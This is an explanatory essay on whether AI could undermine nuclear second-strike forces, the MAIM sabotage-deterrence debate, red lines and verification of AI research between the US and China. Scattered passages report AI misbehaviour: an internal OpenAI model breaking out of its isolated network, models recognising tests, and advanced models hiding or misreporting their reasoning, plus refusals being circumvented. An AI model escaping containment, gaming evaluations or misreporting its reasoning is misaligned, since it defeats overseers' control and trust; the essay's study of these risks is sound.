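Strategists disagree about whether destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think it would be pointless to destroy 90 per cent of Russia's weapons, because the rest would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, whose supporters think the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 matters. Better AI cannot settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what a leader would be willing to lose.

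### The decline of concealment

Countries protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as in a concrete silo, or by hiding them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers have weakened both methods. By their estimate, better guidance raised the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 80 per cent in 2017. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors also watch more places more often, and computers can search the data they collect. Lieber and Press did not think every arsenal had become vulnerable, but they argued that a country trying to hide its weapons can fail if its rivals get better at finding them.

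The US Navy set a precedent by tracking Soviet submarines rather well for parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and Moscow was slow to adapt.

AI could speed up the decline in states' ability to hide nuclear weapons. The United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine, and software that searched all of it might reveal hidden weapons without any new satellites.

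### Submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide. An AI-assisted search would combine faint clues, including sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and wakes that satellites might spot on the surface.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that worry analysts most and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, would improve detection of missile submarines. The improvement looked gradual, and Sanchez considers a serious threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Among the other methods, quantum sensors do not address the problems that limit detection today, and lasers and satellites would need advances far beyond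 anything now plausible, according to the abstract of an MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Tom Stefanick (2025), a specialist in undersea warfare, similarly expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He points out that a detector sensitive enough to notice a very quiet submarine will also produce many false alarms. Better software eases this trade-off but cannot remove it.

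American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in defended waters near home. Stefanick thinks new sensors and underwater drones will also help China and Russia protect them there, because it is easier to watch nearby seas for American forces hunting them than to search a distant ocean.

Both studies rely on known physics and unclassified sources. A superintelligence might find a method that nobody has considered, and no survey of existing sensors can rule that out.

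### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find these trucks in satellite images. Even a rough location helps an attacker, because a nuclear warhead can destroy a truck without landing very close to it.

*Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis by Thomas MacDonald, estimates that tracking mobile launchers by radar would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald concludes that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the system. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads and decoy trucks. In a crisis, a country could also attack the satellites.

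The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began in February 2026, offers some practical evidence. By early April, American forces had struck more than 12,300 targets, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Yet American intelligence judged that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. Israeli officials put the working share at about a quarter, but they left out buried launchers. In May the American estimate rose to about 70 per cent of mobile launchers, according to a New York Times report cited in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Part of the reason may be that Iran had regained access to underground sites, as Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported.

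The attackers in Iran used conventional weapons, and nuclear weapons would have destroyed more. But the attackers also had weeks and faced a much weaker country, while an attacker would have minutes against Russia or China.

Mobile launchers are most exposed in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China usually keep these launchers in their garrisons and only a few submarines at sea, so a surprise attack would face mostly fixed targets. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. This is a real weakness, but a government that felt threatened could send its launchers onto the roads within days.

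### Missile defence

Pimpale accepts that even a well-planned attack would miss some targets, so the scheme depends on missile defence. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. But if AI made weapons much cheaper to design and build, a superpower might afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

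A missile defence system would have less than half an hour to track and destroy missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States might have to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years to defend against North Korea's long-range missiles alone. The side firing the missiles can add decoys, which generally cost less than interceptors. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would have to be trained on data about enemy decoys, and the enemy could hide that data or falsify it during missile tests.

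Russia is developing other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly for a very long time and approach from unexpected directions. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) treats the missile partly as a hedge against future defences, and notes that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. Such a weapon can support deterrence by preserving a second strike. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, the United States might think an attack had begun.

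James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into another country and hide them in advance, since smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders. A near-perfect missile shield might encourage rivals to do this, which would be worse for everyone than missiles in silos.

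### Command systems

A cyberattack on nuclear command is the hardest route to assess, because governments keep the details secret and AI is already changing hacking. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft.

Delaney and Fearon both emphasise air gaps, which separate a computer from outside networks. Air gaps are not a complete defence. Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, probably on a portable drive, and nuclear forces need some radio links. Fearon suggests protecting these links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

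An attacker would also struggle to know whether the malware would work. Testing it on the real network would risk discovery, and the victim might interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. Even a successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim restored contact with them.

Some countries have prepared for losing all contact with their nuclear forces. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

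### Edward Geist's case for deception

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may do more to help states hide their nuclear forces than to help their enemies find them. A fully disarming first strike depends on sensor fusion, which combines reports from satellites, sonar, radar and intercepted messages into one reliable picture. Geist thinks this problem may be beyond any computer, because the number of possible pictures grows so quickly with the number of objects. If 100 objects could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

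Winter-Levy is unsure about going that far. An attacker with enough warheads to hit all 100 objects does not have to work out the right combination. But decoys are cheap, and each extra one would then use up another warhead.

AI can also improve deception by designing decoys, generating false signals and planning when to move launchers. Researchers have hidden cars from image-recognition systems by putting a specially designed pattern on the roof. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, quotes Geist's phrase for AI in this role, a "fog of war machine". Fearon points out that even a superintelligence cannot predict a commander's choice between options if the commander makes it by tossing a coin in private.

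Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are more cautious about who gains. They think the same technologies could either expose mobile forces or help them survive. Still, Geist's argument seems stronger when the arsenal is large and varied, because the attacker must be nearly certain about every weapon, while the defender only has to create some doubt.

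### Whether the defender has time

Most of these countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. It usually would, because even a brilliant interceptor design has to be manufactured and tested, the military has to train with it, and rivals would notice thousands of new satellites. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether one side can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than the other can adapt, which would open a "window of vulnerability".

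*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States built a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been tempted to attack before the Soviets caught up, and the Soviets would have been tempted to preempt that attack. Progress has so far been slow enough to avoid this situation, but automated military research might change that. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could, in two to five years, gain the ability to disarm a rival.

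In two years, a rival could build decoys, disperse launchers and put more submarines to sea, though perhaps not replace a whole class of submarines. A secret software improvement is more worrying. If AI suddenly became able to extract much more from existing satellite and sonar data, the other side might not know that its weapons could now be found, and would have no particular reason to move them.

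### Would superintelligence bring dominance anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that the sole owner of a superintelligence could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Their case therefore doesn't depend on any one weapon, and countermeasures to known threats don't fully answer it. They also argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. If the builder lost control of a superintelligence, a rival's ability to retaliate against the builder would be no protection.

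Nuclear weapons may still protect a country that is far behind in AI. An essay from the Modern War Institute quotes a comparison between a country with sole possession of superintelligence and the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear power, could not destroy cities in Spain. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but is now very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one when its survival is at stake. It may not want to bid so high over a disputed island, so AI could still decide smaller conflicts.

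*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues more broadly that neither the United States nor China would automatically become dominant by building AGI. Either country would have to use AGI for particular tasks, at a reasonable cost, to gain wealth, military power or influence, and these efforts would sometimes fail. CNAS still takes the danger seriously enough to recommend an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China.

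Delaney separates a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let its holder get its way with almost no harm to itself. With a decisive advantage, the United States could be sure of winning a war against China but still lose several cities if a few Chinese warheads survived its attack. That risk would restrain the United States unless its advantage were overwhelming.

### The weakest claim in the argument for MAIM

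These doubts apply most directly to the first of Delaney's three claims, that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Delaney's own main objection to this claim is that nuclear forces are hard to neutralise. Even a speculative attack with tiny drones that jam missile launchers would probably leave dozens of usable warheads. The claim also requires AI to advance fast enough to give the United States a large lead, but slowly enough for China to notice. Influential people in China are also more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney still gives the claim about a 70 per cent chance of being true, expecting China to pay closer attention as AI improves. Lowering that to 40 per cent would cut the chance of all three claims holding from about 25 to 14 per cent.

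But the second claim, that China would respond with effective sabotage, seems the weakest. Even if China feared an American monopoly, it would have to attack a nuclear-armed country, which would be dangerous for the same reason that conquering China would be. China could more safely steal American models and stay close behind. The third claim, that the United States would back down, seems a little stronger, because by then it would be choosing between a negotiated slowdown and a possible world war.

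### Why fear may be enough

If Chinese leaders accepted the technical case for their own deterrent, they would have much less reason to sabotage American AI, but they may not accept it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can do. Chinese planners cannot inspect secret American programmes and may assume the worst about them, much as they and Russian planners do about missile defence.

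Geist raised this problem well before the debate about MAIM, when he told the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate". An AI system could cause this fear even if it did not work. Fearon thinks a planned surprise first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

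Instead of resorting to sabotage, a frightened government can build more warheads, keep more launchers on the road or let junior commanders order a launch if they lose contact with the capital. It controls these steps itself, and none of them requires attacking the United States. However, keeping more launchers on the road raises the risk of accidents, and wider authority to launch makes an unauthorised launch more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers could also move towards hair-trigger alert and start to treat ambiguous signals as attacks. China would probably try to repair its deterrent first, and turn to sabotage if it believed that American AI was improving faster than it could make the repairs.

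## Could the United States and China recognise a red line?

Chinese leaders would have to find out how fast American AI was improving before they could decide that it was improving too fast for them to keep up. Each country needs a red line, meaning a stated or understood limit whose crossing triggers a response, and each must notice in time when the other crosses it. Fallout reveals a secret nuclear test, but according to the Modern War Institute essay on AI and deterrence, the first superintelligence will probably have no equivalent sign, and people may take some time to agree that it has arrived.

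### What a rival can see

Data centres are much easier to find than ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. One with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

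Sales records also help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, and that a determined state could perhaps hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in one place, though the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be better at locating chips than researchers who rely on public sources.

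A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would need almost a year to train the illustrative frontier model described earlier, compared with five weeks for 100,000. So a state would struggle to train a frontier model in secret, but it might manage. States might also try hiding data centres under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it was unclear whether such sites could be large enough to train frontier models, and nobody had seriously studied how to detect them.

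### What stays hidden

Satellites can show how much computing power a country has, but not how well it uses it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American rivals. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). DeepSeek attributed the model's efficiency partly to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

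*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need a lot of chips to find out which ideas were worth using.

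Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the research AI does by itself. The change from AI-assisted to automated research may not happen on any particular day. In mid-2026 Scher judged that humans were still important at the leading companies, but expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. In June 2026 Anthropic published an account of its progress towards automation, which CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called arguably the most important of several dramatic developments involving the company that month. A foreign government would have to decide whether to believe the company's account.

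Companies also have better models than the ones they sell. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition months before its planned release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an unreleased "Model 2" ahead of its best public model, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Mills's sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) said that by November the unreleased models at both companies were far more powerful than the public ones. Some of what these models do still becomes public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

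Restraint can be just as hard to see. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal model broke out of its isolated network. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 18 November, almost seven weeks after the pause ended. Schelling's point that threats need promises applies here, because a state gets no credit for stopping if its rival can't tell that it has.

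Spies surely know more than the public does. Arnold thinks China may find it easier to monitor American labs than the reverse, because security at those labs has been lax, although there are at least a dozen of them to watch. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, but their close ties to a state that keeps people under heavy surveillance would make them hard for American agents to infiltrate. American companies are also becoming harder to watch. OpenAI now disconnects its frontier training systems from the internet to contain its own models, which should also keep out some foreign hackers.

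### How far behind is China?

Anyone can test a released model, yet estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary widely. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

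Within a week of the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had tested how well Kimi K3 could hack. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models succeeded about 20 times in gaining the ability to run arbitrary code, and Kimi K3 never did.

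Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Axios pointed to tests of web programming and general conversation, where Kimi K3 did very well. The choice of test matters for open-weight models generally, which include most of the leading Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

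Estimates still differed in the autumn. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models were three to six months behind and might fall nine months behind, as the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad or copy American models. The best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47, although the index's method had recently changed.

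Better measurements might not settle the matter. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that American fears often rest on things that matter less than they seem. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't do much AI research with the extra power unless it has enough advanced chips.

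All these comparisons use released models, so the true American lead is probably larger, unless Chinese companies are holding back their best models just as much. Mills reports that people inside the American companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. If the companies did stop, China would lose its easiest way of judging American progress and would have to rely more on spies and guesswork.

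### David Abecassis's seven conditions

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis applies a standard checklist for successful deterrence to the threat of sabotage:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is believed to have the means to carry out the threat.
5. It is believed to have the will.
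6. The threatened loss is greater than what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is its lack of a clear red line that rivals can monitor. By contrast, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be obvious to everyone, even though the United States does not say exactly how it would respond. In AI development, a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so harmless and forbidden projects may look the same until very late. Abecassis calls the distance between them "breakout" distance and thinks it is too short for a rival to notice and respond.

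A state could also approach the line in small steps. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of a company's research this spring, 85 per cent by summer and 90 per cent by winter. Strategists call this tactic "salami slicing", because no single step looks worth a war. Even the developers often can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve it considerably after testing it, with further training or better tools.

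The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections is also circular. Without inspections, a state can't see whether a rival has crossed the red line, so it can hardly threaten to punish the crossing. It could instead threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival admitted inspectors. Abecassis considers this unprecedented and warns that states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

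On the other conditions, Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, noting that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. The seventh condition may or may not hold, since cautious leaders may avoid an expensive project that will probably fail, while frightened ones may gamble on it. The essay's solution is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. This would be easier to monitor but would also prevent or delay much useful AI.

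### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a government could make. It could miss a real breakthrough, perhaps because its spies didn't hear about a powerful new design, and find out only once the rival had superintelligence. Or it could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and start a needless conflict.

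Reducing the risk of missing a breakthrough tends to increase the risk of a needless attack, and vice versa. Let p be the chance that a suspicious project is close to a breakthrough, L the loss from ignoring a project that is, and W the loss from attacking one that is not. If an attack would certainly work, attacking looks better whenever p × L is larger than (1 − p) × W. A government that thinks a missed breakthrough is nine times as bad as a needless attack should therefore attack once p is above 10 per cent.

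Suppose that one suspicious project in 50 is real, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90 per cent of the real projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 16 per cent of alarms would then be genuine, but the government would still attack, because that is above its threshold. These numbers are invented, but any government that sees defeat as a catastrophe will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Starting with mild sabotage helps, because a mistake then does less harm.

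Arnold adds that speed could make both mistakes more likely. If a breakthrough might happen in days or weeks, a government can't wait for better evidence. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first, which makes waiting even more dangerous.

Gathering more intelligence may not reduce tensions either. A spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets, and may be doing both. Governments also have a good reason to understate their progress if looking advanced invites sabotage, and Arnold expects AI to make such disinformation more convincing.

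### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does have a red line, the start of an intelligence recursion, which they think would clearly justify sabotage. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They think it works by shaping how a rival perceives risk, which a government can also do through deliberate ambiguity or regular talks. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and nobody has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. Laws influence what people do even when they use imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague,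 and give "AGI" as an example. But they expect governments to clarify what they mean over time. If talks fail, they say, a government can use an early act of sabotage to show its rival that it has gone too far.

This meets the demand for a clearly stated line, but it does less to solve the problem of seeing when a rival crosses it. If someone shut down the American power grid, everyone would know something terrible had happened, and the uncertainty would be about the American response. With a recursion, the rival may not know that anything has happened. Even with months of warning, a government that took most of that time to find out would have little left in which to respond.

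Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Arnold that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, not just for MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve visibility, and a frightened state might attack anyway. But MAIM is supposed to deter, and poor visibility makes that harder. If a government thinks superintelligence is worth 50 times what the project costs, its rivals would have to catch at least 98 per cent of such projects in time to make them not worth attempting, even if sabotage never failed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections and other checks will eventually make this possible, and will support earlier red lines with more room for error, so their reply depends on how well those checks would work.

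### Three possible red lines

The main candidates for a red line are a limit on compute, a ban on fully automated AI research, and a limit on the capabilities a model shows in tests.

| Red line | Can a rival see it? | Can both sides define it? | Can they verify it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Mostly, at sites above about 10,000 H100s | Yes, as a number of operations or chips | Probably at declared sites, but not at hidden ones |
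| Fully automated AI research | Hardly, without spies or inspectors | Roughly, because automation grows by degrees | Doubtful with today's methods |
| Tested capability | Only with access to the model | Yes, for a particular test | Often too late, because the model already exists |

A compute threshold is the easiest red line to write down, but the number is hard to choose. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The illustrative frontier model, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶, would exceed two of the four. A high ceiling would allow models like today's, while a low one would be easy to exceed in secret, since 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same compute, so the ceiling would have to keep falling.

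Companies are also changing how they use their chips. Qian cites an estimate that initial training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, took 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take about 7 per cent by late 2026. The share for later training, which includes practice at solving problems, has risen from about 5 to 55 per cent. A limit that covered only initial training would therefore miss most of the compute these companies use.

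New chips would be fairly easy to track, because three companies make the advanced memory they need and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Existing chips would be harder to track. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run their own checks alongside a joint technical body. The paper acknowledges that satellites and spies alone would not catch every dangerous violation, so the treaty would also encourage insiders to report violations.

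A ban on fully automated research comes closest to what rivals fear. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on AI research, some of which governments could use now. They could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers or ask employees to sign statements that their company is obeying the rules. The US financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has done so.

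Better methods, such as AI inspectors, need more work. Software could check whether models were doing forbidden research, but only on chips the inspectors knew about. Automation makes secret projects harder to catch, because copies of an AI can run in a hidden data centre and a project with few human staff has few potential whistleblowers. But people would object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

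Tests of a model are not good enough, although they seem more objective. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with a nuclear treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. AI has no comparable measurement that experts all accept. A test can show that a model has a capability but can't rule one out. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Mills's sources say the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it.

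Testers also need access to the model. CAISI and AISI took a week to produce a preliminary report on one ability of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already released. A secret model would be much harder to test, because its owner would have to hand it over and could make it look weaker than it is.

The most workable arrangement would probably combine the first two lines. A large concentration of chips would trigger an inspection for automated research rather than an attack. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow such research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP recommends that Washington use its existing talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying limits. Until inspections begin, a state wrongly accused of starting a recursion will struggle to prove its innocence.

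## When would a state attack a rival's AI project?

Suppose Chinese intelligence agencies report that an American company has handed its research over to AI systems, and China's leaders believe the report. They could launch a preventive attack on the project, steal the company's models, build more missiles, open negotiations or do nothing.

Whether China would attack an American AI project depends on what it fears from the project, how long an attack would delay it, how the United States would retaliate, and whether waiting would make things worse. Roughly, attacking looks better than waiting when r × D is larger than w × W. Here D is the loss from American dominance, r is how much the attack lowers the chance of that dominance, W is the loss from a major war, and w is the chance that the attack starts one. If dominance and war look equally bad, and an attack has a 20 per cent chance of starting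 a war, it must lower the chance of dominance by more than 20 percentage points. Delay helps China only if it makes American dominance less likely. If China uses an extra year to catch up, r may be large, but if the United States resumes with the same lead, r is close to zero.

### The beliefs that make an attack likely

In a May 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identified the variables that push a state towards preventive war. The finished study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios. Clark (2025) quotes the main variables in *Import AI 430*: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by attacking, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.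 Conflict here includes extreme demands that the rival makes once it is stronger, even if it never attacks.

The study concludes that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger rises further if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Even then, they would have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war that might destroy their own country. That is very hard to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons, and the study rates the absolute probability of war as low.

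Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that experts who advise governments and convince politicians that AGI will transform the world may also convince them that a rival's AGI is worth going to war to stop. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

The RAND study also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for MAIM, which mostly describes a lagging state attacking the leader. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would have seen what AGI can do, and could use it to plan the attack and defend against retaliation. A lagging state would be guessing about the threat and attacking a stronger opponent.

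Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to war. Politicians have no experience of superintelligence, so they may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over something that looks as harmless as a data centre. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, however, and a government could not photograph an AI's self-improvement.

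### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A country that leads in AI could try to remove its rival's motive to attack by promising not to abuse its lead. Both sides would be better off if the promise held, because war is so destructive. But the promise has to bind the leading country even after that country has become strong enough to break it safely. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. It can cause a war even when both governments know all the facts and neither has misjudged the other.

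Suppose China and the United States are dividing something worth 100, and China now has 40. A war today would destroy 30 and leave China with 25 and the United States with 45. If the United States builds superintelligence first, it could leave China with 5. Both would prefer a deal that guaranteed China 30 and the United States 70 to a war. But once the United States has superintelligence, it can take 95, and nothing forces it to settle for 70. China would prefer the deal to war only if it were more than 80 per cent sure that the United States would keep its word.

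*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. One approach is a costly signal, a sacrifice that a sincere government would make and an insincere one would not. Such signals often work in ordinary diplomacy but work badly here. Beijing would learn little if Washington spent a fortune on reassuring it, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it could dominate everyone. An aggressive government might even spend more than a sincere one, since it has more to gain.

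Breaking a public vow would damage America's reputation, but that may not be enough to deter it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter less to a country that no longer needed them. The United States could instead place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest think this is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. However, the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, and after an AI-driven economic boom, even sums that are enormous today could be too small.

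A Chinese official might trust the current American president but not the next one, or might expect any president to become more aggressive once dominance was within reach. American leaders' past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would act then, because none of them has ever held that much power.

Another approach would make it impossible for the United States to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. For example, American developers could build models that lack the necessary abilities, or that refuse to design such weapons even when the government asks. But users often find ways around refusals, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without these limits. Even a model that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons.

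The guarantee would also have to hold for later models, so each model would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction. Patell and Guest point out that this conflicts with AI safety, because developers need to be able to change a model's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong.

Some of these difficulties shrink if China is unsure that superintelligence would be decisive. If, in the example above, there is an even chance that superintelligence changes nothing and China keeps its 40, China needs to be only about 20 per cent sure of American restraint before waiting looks better than war. Restraint also need not last forever if China expects to catch up. Patell and Guest therefore think modest measures could be worthwhile, such as regular diplomacy, and rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how American models should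 behave. They object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who say that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, never consider whether a government could deliberately build some trust.

A promise from Washington might still matter even though private companies, not the American government, are building the most advanced models. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private AI lab, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might likewise treat a company's carelessness as a deliberate act by the American government.

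### How much time past attacks have bought

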